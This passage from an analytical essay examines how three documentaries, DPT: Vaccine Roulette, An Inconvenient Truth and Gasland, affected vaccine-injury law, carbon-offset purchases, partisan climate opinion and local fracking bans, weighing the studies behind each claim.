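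Geneticists later explained many of the children's illnesses. Dravet syndrome is a severe form of epilepsy that usually results from a mutation in SCN1A, a gene for a channel that carries sodium into nerve cells. A baby with the syndrome seems healthy at first. Seizures begin in the first year, often with a fever, and learning difficulties follow. Babies have several vaccinations in those same months, and the whole-cell vaccine often caused a fever, so it could bring on the first seizure of a disease the child already had. A mother like Gaugart would have seen that seizure follow the vaccination.

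If the vaccine were doing the damage, children whose seizures began after a shot should fare worse than others with the same mutation. Korff (2015), in *Vaccinations and Dravet Syndrome*, summarises a Dutch study of 77 children with Dravet syndrome that tested this. Children whose first seizure followed a vaccination were younger when it happened, but their development did not suffer more. Verbeek, van der Maas and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence of SCN1A-Related Dravet Syndrome among Children Reported with Seizures following Vaccination*, reviewed 1,269 Dutch children and confirmed the syndrome in only a small minority. Most of the others had probably had brief seizures with a fever, which rarely do lasting harm.

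Thompson could not have known about the mutation in 1982. She could have explained that an injury following a vaccination does not prove the vaccine caused it, but the film's political force came from mothers whom nobody could accuse of seeking profit, officials who sounded evasive, and viewers with a personal reason to phone in and join up. None of that depended on the vaccine having caused the injuries. The same elements worked again in *Vaxxed* (2016), a film by the former doctor Andrew Wakefield that alleged a cover-up of a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In *A Free People, Controlled Only by God*, a study of vaccine critics in Jerusalem, a mother cites *Vaxxed* in explaining why her youngest child has had no vaccines, although her doubts began when an older child had trouble walking after a booster. Critics have also challenged the accuracy of *The AI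 Doc* and of scenes in *Gasland*. Inaccurate films can still be influential, so a film's influence is not evidence that its makers were right.

### The case for and against the Act

The law had a sound argument behind it, even though the alarm that led to it was mistaken. Vaccines do occasionally injure people, as the polio vaccine injured Hawkins's son, and the case for compensating the injured does not depend on DTP having caused brain damage. Lawsuits, whatever their merits, were also a real threat to the vaccine supply. Reporting rules and plain information about risks were useful in themselves, and the review that the Act ordered helped correct the claim that had inspired the law.

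The Act also paid for injuries that the vaccine may not have caused. An early study for a federal advisory body, ACUS (1991), found that 51 of the first 62 awards concerned pertussis or DTP vaccine. By October 2008 the programme had compensated 1,263 DTP claims and dismissed 2,674. Many of these families needed help with a disabled child, but people could easily take an award as official confirmation that the vaccine was to blame. A 1999 federal audit, *Vaccine Injury Compensation*, found that the programme was also struggling to settle claims quickly, although it had been promoted partly for its speed.

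The liability protection now attracts the most opposition. The Vaccine Safety Research Foundation's petition *Repeal the 1986 Vaccine Injury Law* (2026) argues that shielding manufacturers from lawsuits removes a reason to test their products rigorously. This argument is serious, and it became stronger in 2011, when the Supreme Court ruled that the Act bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine, which is roughly what the Idaho family had argued. But the protection is partial, as the 2026 paper *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths* explains, so the petition's phrase "blanket legal immunity" overstates it. Using government figures, the paper also counts just over 10,000 successful claims for more than five billion doses between 2006 and 2023, or about two per million.

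Some critics would keep the principle of the Act. Malone (2026), in *Congress Gave Big Pharma Immunity. Vaccine Victims Got the Bill*, calls it an imperfect bargain, under which about half of decided claims have been paid. He mainly criticises a 2005 law that sends people with COVID-19 vaccine claims to a separate programme, which has compensated fewer than one in a hundred.

The dispute has also reached the government. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, once chaired an anti-vaccine group, and in September 2026 he told its conference that it had a friend in the White House (PBS News, *RFK Jr. speaks at conference for anti-vaccine group he founded*, 2026). Three weeks later his department announced a clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research,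 reporting*, 2026). The payments build on the reporting duty that the 1986 Act created. More reports could help researchers spot a rare injury sooner, but each one records only that an illness followed a shot, as the mothers' stories did in 1982.

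## An Inconvenient Truth (2006): short-lived action and the question of backlash

Lea Thompson's vaccine film led some of its viewers to form a lobby, but the practical advice in *An Inconvenient Truth*, released 24 years later, was mostly about private habits. Directed by Davis Guggenheim, the film is largely a lecture in which Al Gore, the former Democratic vice-president, sets out the evidence for global warming and its likely consequences. Gore ends by urging Americans to act, but the specific suggestions appear only during the credits, and most are steps such as driving less, using less hot water and checking tyre pressure.

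An Inconvenient Truth was a great success for a documentary, taking about $24 million at American cinemas and winning an Academy Award. In 2007 Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Admirers credit the film with alerting the public to climate change. Critics, some of them environmentalists, say that its focus on Gore, a Democratic politician, helped turn Republicans against climate policy. Researchers have measured unusually well how the film affected what people bought, but its effect on Republicans is much harder to determine.

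### Carbon offsets near the cinemas and far from them

Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, looked for a change in purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments to projects such as reforestation or renewable energy that are meant to cancel out the buyer's own emissions. Some experts doubt how much carbon these projects save, but a purchase still shows that the buyer was willing to pay. Carbonfund, a non-profit retailer, gave him records of 12,902 offsets sold between March 2006 and March 2008, with the date, the price and the buyer's US zip code. The average offset cost about $103 and typically covered a year's emissions. The distributor gave him a list of the 1,389 zip codes where the film had played.

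He chose to study carbon offsets because the film was more likely to have a measurable effect on them than on electricity use. Only about 2% of the people living near the cinemas bought a ticket. Even if every one of them had cut their home electricity use by a tenth, which is optimistic, average use in the area would have fallen by only 0.2%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Concern about the climate is one of the main reasons people buy offsets, so the film could plausibly have changed sales enough to show up in the records.

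Jacobsen divided the 3,917 zip codes where anyone had bought an offset from Carbonfund into 3,029 within 10 miles of a zip code that showed the film and 888 farther away. If the film led people to buy offsets, sales should have risen more in the closer zip codes, where it was easier to see.

Difference-in-differences tests whether the usual gap in offset purchases between places near a cinema showing the film and places farther away widened while the film was showing. Comparing only sales before and after the release would have been misleading, because the offset market was growing quickly and sales jumped every December. Comparing only near and far places in the summer of 2006 would also have been misleading, because the near places were richer, better educated and more densely populated, and they bought more offsets all the time.

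In an ordinary month, people in the near group bought about 7.4 offsets for every one bought in the far group. In June and July 2006, when the film earned 82% of its cinema takings, they bought about 11. The far group's sales stand in for what would have happened near the cinemas without the film, so the estimated effect is the growth in that ratio:

11.1 ÷ 7.4 − 1 ≈ 0.5, or a rise of about 50%.

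Jacobsen used proportions because the groups differed so much in size. If sales had doubled everywhere for some unrelated reason, the near group would have gained far more offsets than the far group, and comparing raw numbers would have made the film appear responsible for the difference.

He estimated that the number of offsets rose by between 45% and 63%, depending on the statistical model, and that the amount spent rose by 55%. Allowing for differences in education, income and population density lowered the estimate only slightly, to about 40%. The rise was larger close to the cinemas, at 50% within five miles and 26% between five and ten miles, although the second figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

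Sales in the two groups moved in parallel before the film opened and again after it left cinemas, which is good evidence that they would have done so that summer without it. Any other cause would have to raise sales mainly near the cinemas, begin in the month the film opened and end as it closed. Carbonfund did no local advertising, so its own marketing is an unlikely cause. Local publicity for the film fits the pattern better, but most people would count that as part of the film's influence.

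National publicity, including Gore's interviews and the magazine covers, also reached people far from the cinemas, and the method subtracts any change that occurred in both groups. The 50% therefore measures the effect of having the film nearby. If the news coverage also led people in remote towns to buy offsets, the total effect was larger than Jacobsen's estimate.

The 50% estimate also rests on few purchases. Carbonfund sold 544 offsets in the near group during those two months, 11 times the far group's total of about 50. Ten more purchases in the far group would have roughly halved the estimated rise. Jacobsen's most cautious estimate is 45%, with a margin of error running from under 10% to more than 80%. The film very probably increased sales, but the 50% figure is too imprecise to rely on heavily.

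### A large percentage of very little

The effect was smaller and statistically uncertain in August and September, and close to zero by October. Sales did not then dip below their usual level, as they would have if people had only bought offsets earlier than planned, so the summer's extra purchases were additional. An annual offset bought in June 2006 ran out in June 2007, but Jacobsen found no second rise in sales that summer. Carbonfund emailed its customers often but did not tell them when their year was up, so some may have forgotten to renew, but their concern was not strong enough to bring them back without a reminder.

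The effect was tiny in absolute terms. Of the 544 offsets sold near the cinemas in June and July 2006, people would have bought about 362 without the film. The film led to the other 182, worth $16,150, which is the 50% increase. Judging by ticket sales, about 3.7 million people saw the film, so Carbonfund gained roughly one extra sale for every 20,000 viewers.

Carbonfund had at most 2.5% of the market. Jacobsen estimates that if every other retailer had the same increase, the film led to 7,280 extra purchases nationally. That would be about one for every 500 viewers. The offsets would cover 117,000 tons of carbon dioxide, roughly the annual emissions of 5,500 American households, out of more than 100 million.

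The percentage is large only because hardly anyone was buying offsets to begin with. A 0.2% fall in household electricity use would not have shown up in the data, but by Jacobsen's estimate it would have saved far more carbon than all the extra offsets. Because so few people bought offsets, he could measure the film's effect on them, but that effect mattered little for the climate. He accepts this, and argues that the film can have had an appreciable effect only if the offsets were a sign of a wider change in opinion and behaviour.

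### Willingness, action and the national polls

Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, surveyed ordinary cinemagoers and a separate group of students. Watching the film increased people's knowledge of the causes of global warming, their concern for the environment and their willingness to reduce their own emissions. But a month later, the students' willingness had not necessarily led to action. The Conversation also describes a British experiment in which people who watched selected clips felt more empowered and more motivated to change how they lived, though it does not show whether they then changed anything. The attitude gains from *The Age of Stupid* had disappeared 10 to 14 weeks later.

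Nolan's results are consistent with Jacobsen's. Viewers can buy an offset in a few minutes while the film is still fresh in their minds, but driving less or using less hot water means a slight inconvenience every day for years. If the urge to act lasts a few weeks, it will produce some one-off purchases and not many new habits. A campaign that wanted more from viewers would have to ask for something they could finish quickly or give them a reason to come back. Nolan's paper ends with recommendations for using the film to change behaviour.

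National polls are the most promising evidence of a larger effect. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans blaming human activity for global warming rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006, and Jacobsen thinks it plausible that the film caused at least some of the increase. The timing fits, and a nine-point change is too big to be chance alone.

The nine-point rise is still only suggestive. The 41% in Pew Research Center's *Little Consensus on Global Warming* (2006) comes from interviews on 14 to 19 June, almost two weeks after the film's national release, so it is not a true pre-release figure. Too few people bought tickets to move a national poll by nine points on their own, so news coverage would have to account for nearly all of the rise. Answers to Gallup's question on the causes of warming barely changed over a longer period.

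The July figure was a peak, whatever caused it. It slipped to 47% by August, and Pew Research Center's *A Deeper Partisan Divide Over Global Warming* (2008) reports that it was still 47% in April 2008. It then fell to 34% in 2010, lower than before the rise, and recovered to 42% by October 2012 (Pew Research Center, 2012). Twenty years after the film, the figure is about where it was that summer. Pew put it at 48% in May 2026, little changed in a decade, according to *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026), a summary by the science-education group NCSE.

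### Did Gore turn Republicans against climate policy?

If the film had persuaded Democrats and antagonised Republicans, the two shifts might have largely cancelled out in the national average even as the country became more divided.

The argument that the film caused a backlash rests on party cues. Few people have the time or training to judge climate science, so many adopt the view of politicians they trust. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that when public attitudes harden and drift apart, the behaviour of political leaders is often the cause. Voters may also reject a position because a politician they distrust supports it, an effect political scientists attribute to an out-group cue. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, uses this idea to challenge the usual explanation of Republican climate denial,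 which blames conservative media and industry-funded sceptics. It argues that Republicans mostly heard about climate change from Democrats and liberals, and recoiled. Gore had run for president against George W. Bush in 2000, which made him a very strong out-group cue for Republicans.

But the parties had begun to separate well before the film. Farrell (2007), in *Global warming as a partisan issue*, quotes survey figures from the political scientists Snyder, Shapiro and Bloch-Elkon. In 1998, 31% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats believed that the planet was warming. By 2006 the figures were 26% and 46%, widening the gap from 8 points to 20. Gallup found that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming fell from 40% to 33% after Bush took office in 2001, largely because Republicans became less worried. It suggested that Bush's scepticism might have influenced them.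 When Pew Research Center interviewed people in mid-June 2006, 54% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans blamed human activity for global warming. The film had been on national release for less than two weeks, so it cannot have opened this 30-point gap.

It could still have widened one. Pew asked the same questions over the next two years, and the answers by party show when Republicans moved:

| | June 2006 | January 2007 | April 2008 |
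|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans who saw solid evidence of warming | 58% | 62% | 49% |
| Democrats who saw solid evidence of warming | 81% | 86% | 84% |
| Republicans who blamed human activity | 24% | – | 27% |
| Democrats who blamed human activity | 54% | – | 58% |

In January 2007, after the film had run in cinemas and come out on DVD, Republicans were slightly more likely to accept that the planet was warming than they had been in June 2006. Gallup's March 2007 survey found that worry about warming had recovered since 2004 among supporters of both parties. If there was a Republican backlash against the film, it took at least half a year to appear.

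The drop came later, reaching 13 points by April 2008. Over roughly the same period, the share of Republicans who thought global warming should be a top priority for the president and Congress fell from 23% to 12%. Gore was prominent then, collecting the Oscar and the Nobel Prize. But Democrats had also taken control of Congress in January 2007 and a presidential campaign had begun, so Republican voters were hearing about the climate from many other Democrats too. The share of Republicans blaming human activity did not fall. The Republicans who changed their minds seem to have been mostly people who had never thought humans were responsible and who now doubted that the planet was warming.

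The same poll shows a pattern typical of party cues. Among Democrats, 75% of college graduates blamed human activity, compared with 52% of those without a degree. Among Republicans, the figures were 19% and 31%. If the problem were simply ignorance of the science, education should have pushed both parties the same way. More educated people generally follow politics more closely, and so know their party's positions better. Similarly, Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about global warming, but did not predict their doubts about evolution, which politicians argue about far less.

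The most detailed evidence that Democrats in particular made Republicans more sceptical about climate change comes from Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001. They then used software to count messages from each party's politicians, among other possible influences, in news coverage from the same years. Scepticism, including among Republicans, moved with the cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. To test whether the link was causal, they also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans. They conclude that Democratic messages provoked a backlash.

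This evidence makes the case against Gore more plausible than the poll dates alone do, but it does not show that his film caused the backlash. Merkley and Stecula measured Democratic voices in the news over almost three decades, and Gore's publicity in 2006 and 2007 is a small part of that. Democratic politicians are also most likely to be in the news about the climate when a bill or treaty is at stake, which is when Republican politicians and conservative commentators have most reason to attack it. It is therefore hard to separate a reaction against Democrats from loyalty to Republicans, and Tesler's findings fit either explanation. Gore probably contributed to the division as one of many Democrats who took up the cause, but it would very likely have grown without the film, since it had been growing for years.

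Because the distributor had favoured liberal areas, Jacobsen also checked whether the rise in offsets depended on how a county had voted in the 2004 presidential election. If anything, the rise was larger in conservative counties. A liberal vote share five points lower was associated with an effect 3.5 percentage points larger, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Jacobsen's result does not prove that Gore did not put conservatives off, because the extra buyers in a conservative county may have been its liberals. Offset sales also could not have measured the kind of backlash critics have in mind. A Republican who concluded from the film, or more likely from the evening news, that global warming was a Democratic scheme would almost certainly never have bought an offset anyway, so there were no sales to lose. Within its wide margin of error, the result does rule out that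 the film moved people to act only in places that already voted for Gore's party.

### A reaction to the message or to the messenger

People who warn about backlash often fail to distinguish two reactions. In one, people hear an argument that contradicts their view and become more committed to that view, whoever makes the argument. In the other, they react to the speaker and might have accepted the same argument from someone else. If the first reaction were common, almost any advocacy documentary would strengthen its opponents' views. If only the second is common, a film-maker can reduce backlash by choosing a different presenter.

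Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested for backlash in three experiments. They asked people for their opinions on gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty, and later randomly assigned them to see information in favour of a policy, against it, or neither. If contrary information caused backlash, opponents of gun control who saw evidence for it should have ended up more opposed than opponents who saw no evidence either way.

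The gun experiment had a nationally representative sample of 2,122 participants and ran less than three weeks after a gunman killed dozens of people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. Tempers were high, which should have favoured backlash. Opinions moved little, and the clearest change was the opposite of what theories of backlash predict. Supporters of stricter gun laws who saw evidence that such laws don't work became seven or eight points less likely to support them. In the death penalty experiment, participants read two summaries of invented research. Supporters' and opponents' answers on whether executions reduce crime both shifted by about one point on a seven-point scale between the most hostile pair of studies and the most favourable.

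The minimum wage experiment is the closest to a documentary, because the participants watched two short videos. On a seven-point scale, opponents of an increase who saw two videos in favour of one ended up about three quarters of a point more favourable than opponents who saw one video from each side, and about four tenths of a point more favourable than those who saw neutral videos. The average opponent did not turn further against an increase, even though one of the two favourable videos starred Robert Reich, a well-known Democrat who was secretary of labor in the administration in which Gore was vice-president.

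Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. Only 11 were statistically significant, but if backlash were as common as people suppose, many more should have been in the opposite direction. In the two experiments with a follow-up at least ten days later, the changes were smaller but had not disappeared. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* later corrected several participant counts and a misprinted table without altering these conclusions.

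The average could have moved towards the evidence even if a few people in each group had moved away from it. Guess and Coppock acknowledge this, and they suspect that backlash may be more likely where the two sides routinely insult each other, as they often do in American climate politics. They also list studies that found backlash. In one, by Zhou, some ways of framing climate change made Republicans less favourable to action. In another, correcting a false belief about vaccines made people who were already wary of them less willing to be vaccinated, and a second study repeated that result. By contrast, Wood and Porter tested 36 versions of a well-known experiment on factual corrections, and only one backfired.

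These results do not contradict Merkley and Stecula. Guess and Coppock distinguish their findings from research on party cues, which can move supporters of the two parties in opposite directions. Their evidence on guns and the death penalty was presented as academic research, without a party label, and nobody told participants in the video experiment what a Republican or a Democrat ought to think. Most people, it seems, can take in an unwelcome argument, but they are less willing to take the other party's side. A voter who has only seen a headline about Gore's Nobel Prize has received the party cue without the argument.

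That would also explain why the film could antagonise people who never watched it. Its audience was small, but anyone who followed the news knew that Gore had made a film about global warming. Republicans who watched the whole film at least had its evidence to weigh against their politics.

Australia complicates this picture because support for climate policy fell there for reasons that may have had little to do with Gore. In *The Success and Failure of An Inconvenient Truth and the Stern Report*, Morrison and Hatfield-Dodds (2011) surveyed Australians at three points in late 2006, asking each time how they would vote in a referendum on cutting emissions at a stated cost to household income. The film opened in Australia between the first and second surveys, during a severe drought, and the second survey coincided with the Stern Report, a British government review of the economics of climate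 change.

After the burst of publicity, support for action at low and moderate cost fell by up to 20%. Support at the highest cost rose slightly, as committed supporters became more willing to pay. Other polling from the same months showed a growing share of Australians, up to 24%, naming climate change among their three most important issues.

Part of the study suggests that the message was the cause. In the first survey, Morrison and Hatfield-Dodds gave some respondents a fuller account of the likely effects of climate change and the uncertainties of preventing it, without mentioning Gore. Those people answered in much the same way as later respondents did after the film, the Stern Report and the drought news. The researchers think that people with a mild preference for action found the detail too complex or too disputed, and so chose to leave things as they were.

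If that is right, this reaction differs from opponents hardening their views, because these people had not been hostile to the policy and many switched to "not sure". But the evidence is thin. The later surveys had only 126 and 136 respondents, nobody compared viewers of the film with non-viewers, and national polls over a longer period showed Australian concern rising. Morrison and Hatfield-Dodds say they cannot claim that the publicity caused the decline, though they call it a catalyst.

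To separate the two reactions, researchers would have to show some Republicans Gore's evidence presented by Gore, show others the same evidence presented by someone they trust, such as a Republican senator or a local farmer, and compare both groups with people who saw neither. If only Gore's version moved people against the policy, the problem would be the messenger. The test is hard to run with *An Inconvenient Truth* itself, because Gore is on screen for most of the film and most American adults in 2006 already had an opinion of him.

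## Gasland (2010) and local bans on fracking

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, dates from the 1940s, but since the early 2000s drillers have combined it with wells that turn sideways to follow the shale layer. This uses far more water than earlier fracking and has let them extract gas from huge deposits such as the Marcellus Shale, beneath Pennsylvania, New York, Ohio and West Virginia.

Josh Fox's *Gasland* made fracking notorious with a few scenes of burning tap water. In the most famous, Colorado landowner Mike Markham holds a lighter to a running tap and the water catches fire. Fox blames nearby gas drilling and says that residents have to organise for themselves because the industry is exempt from the federal law on safe drinking water and regulators seem unwilling to step in. He told Vasi and colleagues that he wanted to inspire activists to campaign for local bans, whereas Gore had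 asked viewers to check their tyre pressure.

By 2015, more than 240 towns and cities in the four Marcellus states had banned fracking. Vasi's team studied *Gasland*'s role by looking at national attention to fracking and at what happened in towns where people screened the film.

### Searches, tweets and newspapers

HBO broadcast *Gasland* nationally in June 2010. The audience was about 1.4 million if 5% of HBO's subscribers watched, though the producers claimed three million. The film received an Oscar nomination early in 2011. Vasi's team expected any national effect to be strongest at these two points, so they tracked Google searches, Twitter messages and newspaper articles month by month.

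Attention jumped after both the broadcast and the nomination. Searches for the film were normally below 5% of the peak level of interest in fracking in those years. They rose above 40% in June 2010, were still about 24% in July, and rose again to about 20% in February 2011. In June 2010, according to the University of Iowa (2015), where Vasi works, people searched for "Gasland" four times as often as for "fracking". The share of Twitter messages that were about fracking increased by about 6% after the broadcast and 9% after the nomination, compared with the month before. More than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking in June 2010 and January 2011 also mentioned the film.

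The word "water" became more common in tweets about fracking after both the broadcast and the nomination, but not in newspaper articles. It rose from 1.2% to 1.6% of the words in tweets after the broadcast, and from 1.5% to 1.8% after the nomination. In newspaper articles it fell from 2% to 1.1% and from 1.3% to 1.1%. The share of "ban" and "moratorium" in tweets rose from 0.3% to 0.6% after the nomination but did not change after the broadcast. In newspapers it never exceeded 0.2% around either date. Vasi and colleagues think that reporters' habit of giving both sides equal weight explains the difference between Twitter and newspapers. Some articles may also have mentioned fracking only in passing, for example in reports on the Oscars.

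Mark Fischetti, then an editor at *Scientific American*, describes in *Oscar finalist in documentary category prompts Scientific American fracking article* how *Gasland* led the magazine to run an article on fracking.

These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, and interest in fracking was already growing. *EPA Tackles Fracking* (Manuel, 2010) reports that in March 2010, three months before the broadcast, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded to public pressure by announcing a study of fracking's effects on water. The film almost certainly caused the sharp jumps in searches for its title, but the long rise in attention that followed is much harder to attribute to it. *Fuel for Debate* (Dokshin, 2017) counts 22 *New York Times* articles on fracking in all the years before 2010 and nearly 40 a month in 2012, by which time drilling had spread and campaigners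 had organised across the country.

### Screenings, protests and bans

After the broadcast, Fox took the film on tour, and residents showed it in libraries, schools and small cinemas. The producers say that more than 150,000 people in 250 cities saw it this way. Organisers used the screenings to bring people together and ask them to take action. Campaigners for later films, such as *The Social Dilemma* (2020), about social media, and *The AI Doc*, have used the same method.

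To test whether screenings of Gasland led to protests and local bans, Vasi's team built a daily record of 3,322 towns and cities in the four Marcellus states over 1,038 days, from July 2010 to May 2013. Fox supplied the dates and places of the screenings. The team took the dates of anti-fracking events from the calendar of the activist website MarcellusProtest.org, and most of the ban dates from the campaign group Food & Water Watch.

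The team analysed this record with event-history models, which estimate the hazard, or how likely something is to happen in a place on a given day if it has not happened there yet. Each time a town held a protest or passed a ban, the team compared it with towns that could have done so at that point but did not, to see whether it was more likely to have had a recent screening. The models also adjust for differences in population, income, unemployment, voting, nearby gas wells and the number of non-profit groups. A town drops out of the analysis of bans once it has passed one. In the analysis of protests, the count of days restarts after each protest.

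The models produce coefficients on a logarithmic scale. To turn one into a ratio, raise the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of the coefficient. For the two months after a screening the coefficient is 0.375, and

*e*^0.375 ≈ 1.45.

A town within five miles of the screening was about 45% more likely to hold an anti-fracking event on any given day in those two months than a similar town with no screening. The table gives the other results, with 95% margins of error calculated from the study's standard errors.

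| Outcome and what the model links it to | Coefficient | Ratio | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event, on the day of a screening | 2.669 | 14.4 | 3.0 to 70 |
| Event, in the two months after a screening | 0.375 | 1.45 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Event, in the four months after a screening | 0.171 | 1.19 | 1.02 to 1.4 |
| Ban, by number of events | 0.765 | 2.15 | 1.3 to 3.5 |
| Ban, by number of screenings, ignoring events | 0.634 | 1.89 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
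| Ban, by number of screenings, allowing for events | 0.511 | 1.67 | 1.0 to 2.8 |

The team entered the numbers of events and screenings as logarithms, so the hazard ratio of 2.15 for bans applies to a town with 2.7 times as many events as another. Doubling the number of events is associated with a hazard of a ban about 70% higher.

Vasi and colleagues conclude that the film affected the law only indirectly, through screenings that led to protests and meetings, which in turn led councils to pass bans. They base this on the last two rows, which show that screenings predicted bans when the model left out these events, but that the link was no longer statistically significant when it included them.

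The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Including the events reduced the coefficient for screenings by only about a fifth, from 0.634 to 0.511, which moved it from just inside the usual threshold of significance to just outside. If the film had led to bans only through these events, the coefficient should have fallen close to zero. Some of the remaining association may reflect organising that wasn't on the activists' calendar, such as phone calls to councillors, and some may be a direct effect on officials who saw the film. Or the councils may have been sympathetic already, since council members in New York and Pittsburgh organised screenings themselves, according to the study.

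Places with more non-profit groups of any kind held more events and were more likely to pass bans, but the number of environmental groups made no significant difference. Most of the groups fighting fracking were new coalitions of people who already belonged to other organisations.

### Did the screenings cause the protests?

The fourteenfold increase on the day of a screening is the largest ratio but the least informative. The researchers counted any gathering to organise opposition as an event, including a debate in a library or college. A public showing of *Gasland* followed by a discussion could easily have qualified, so some screenings may have been counted as both cause and effect. The two-month and four-month estimates are better evidence because they leave out the day of the screening.

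A more serious difficulty is that activists chose many of the screening locations. Fox's team arranged some screenings, and residents who had asked for a copy arranged others. A town with determined opponents of fracking would probably have had both a screening and a protest, even if one did not lead to the other. Counting non-profits does not solve this problem, because the counts come from tax records, which miss the informal, short-lived groups that did much of the campaigning.

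The effect faded, which is some evidence that the film itself led to more events. If towns with screenings had just been more activist to begin with, they should have held more events throughout, and the gap would not have shrunk from 45% over two months to 19% over four. But activists also choose when to show a film. A group that expects a council vote in May may show *Gasland* in March and hold a rally in April, and the data would look the same even if the group would have held the rally without the film.

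Vasi's team tried to address this by matching cities that had screenings with similar cities that did not. Screenings still had a significant effect on events in the following two months. Matching accounts for differences the researchers measured, such as size and income, but not for unmeasured ones, such as a newly formed campaign group or an energy company leasing land nearby. The check also covered only events, not bans. It would have been more revealing to test whether events were already increasing in the weeks before a screening, or whether screenings arranged by Fox's own team had the same effect as those residents requested.

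The screenings probably produced some extra protests and meetings, because the timing fits and the organisers used them for that purpose. The 45% figure is likely too high, since most of the probable errors would exaggerate the film's effect. It is not known how many bans would have failed without the film.

Evidence from abroad has the same weakness. In France, *Fighting Science with Science*, a study of opposition to shale gas, reports that distribution of *Gasland* began in December 2010. In February 2011, 15,000 people attended a rally in the Ardèche. In March, both the governing party and the Socialists introduced bills to ban fracking, and a ban became law that summer. But a journalist had revealed the government's secretive exploration permits in October 2010, before the film arrived. In New Zealand, more than 95% of the 25 people interviewed for *Lightning Rods, Earthquakes, and Regional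 Identities* called the film influential in the national debate, which is good evidence of its reputation but not of its effect.

### Where towns passed bans

Dokshin used the same type of model on New York alone, without data on screenings. Between March 2010 and July 2013, 164 of the state's 994 towns and cities, about one in six, passed a ban or moratorium. Only three of the 65 within ten miles of a proposed gas well did. Bans were most likely about 40 miles from the nearest proposed well, where people feared the drilling but few expected to earn money from it.

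Movements for a ban were about as likely to start near the proposed wells as 40 miles away, but those near the wells usually lost. Landowners there who hoped to lease their land had formed coalitions to bargain with the gas companies, and these coalitions went on to lobby for drilling. In one heavily leased town that did pass a ban, 95 residents spoke at public hearings, 21 of them in favour of fracking. The typical supporter owned 87 acres, and the typical opponent owned fewer than three.

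So if screenings helped towns pass bans, they probably helped most where residents had little to lose from a ban. The local laws also stopped less drilling than one might expect from their number, because most covered land the industry didn't want.

Party politics became more important as fracking became better known. At first, a town's share of Democratic voters made no difference to its chance of passing a ban. By July 2013, towns with a share about 12 points higher were passing bans at nearly two and a half times the rate. The data can't show whether Democratic towns grew more willing to pass bans or Republican towns grew less willing. In one town, supporters of drilling sent every resident a postcard warning that "Liberals are coming to Covert!"

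Fracking became a partisan issue even though Fox, unlike Gore, was not a politician. Dokshin thinks *Gasland* contributed to environmentalists' growing opposition, but other things were changing too. New research had suggested that leaking methane might cancel out the climate advantage of gas over coal, and in 2012 the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation that had supported gas as a cleaner fuel, came out against fracking.

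### Where the methane came from

The Colorado Oil and Gas Conservation Commission, the state's drilling regulator, published a correction of the film that undermines its most famous scene. There are two types of methane. Bacteria produce biogenic methane, often close to the surface, while heat and pressure deep underground produce thermogenic methane, the gas that Colorado's drillers were after. Chemists can tell them apart by their isotopes and by the heavier gases, such as propane, that come with thermogenic methane.

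The commission had tested the water wells of three landowners who appear in the film. The methane in Markham's well and in Renee McClure's was biogenic. Both wells drew on an aquifer that contains coal seams, and in 1976 a state publication had warned of "troublesome amounts" of methane in the aquifer. The methane in the third well, Aimee Ellsworth's, came partly from oil and gas operations, and a company reached a settlement with her.

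Fox also adopted a claim that fracturing had caused gas to bubble up at West Divide Creek, in another part of Colorado. The commission had found in 2004 that the gas came from a well that EnCana had not cemented properly, and it fined the company. The leak was therefore caused by drilling rather than fracturing. Stricter rules on cementing would address that leak, but a ban on fracking might not.

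Phelim McAleer, a film-maker who supports the industry, told Fox that people had reported "burning springs" long before modern drilling. Fox replied, according to HuffPost (2012), that the residents could not light their tap water until after the drilling. His website also quoted a Cornell engineer, Anthony Ingraffea, who said that drilling could push biogenic gas into aquifers in some circumstances. The commission answered that there was no evidence that this had happened to Markham's or McClure's water, and that companies had fractured most of the nearby wells years before either complained. The commission was responsible for preventing contamination, so it had a reason to defend its record, but its laboratory results are more persuasive than the residents' recollections.

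Evidence from elsewhere better supported Fox's general point. Holzman (2011), in *Methane Found in Well Water Near Fracking Sites*, describes a study of 68 private water wells in Pennsylvania and New York. Methane levels were much higher near active drilling, where the average reached a level at which the federal government recommends action. The researchers found no fracturing fluid in the water. They sampled the wells in 2010, about two years after fracking began there, so they could not compare the same wells before and after. Hart Energy, an industry publisher, reported that the EPA's 2015 draft assessment found some cases of contamination but no sign of widespread harm to drinking water. The agency dropped the statement about widespread harm from its final version.

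Gas wells do sometimes put methane into people's water, so Fox's mistake was less serious than the one at the centre of *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*. But viewers who joined the movement because of Markham's tap were probably reacting to methane that had seeped into his water naturally.

### The industry's reply

When Vasi's study came out, Energy in Depth, a campaign that an association of American oil and gas producers had set up in 2009, accepted the finding that the film had been influential and used it to discredit the movement. The campaign ran the headline "Study: Junk Science Film 'Pivotal' to Anti-Fracking Movement" and compared the film's supporters to opponents of vaccines, according to DeSmog (2015), a website critical of the fossil fuel industry. The study did not examine whether Fox's claims were true, so it does not support the charge of fraud. Another industry writer attacked the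 study's funding before reading it. The Harmony Institute, which studies the social influence of media and whose founder was a co-author, did support part of the data collection, so the team had some interest in finding an effect.

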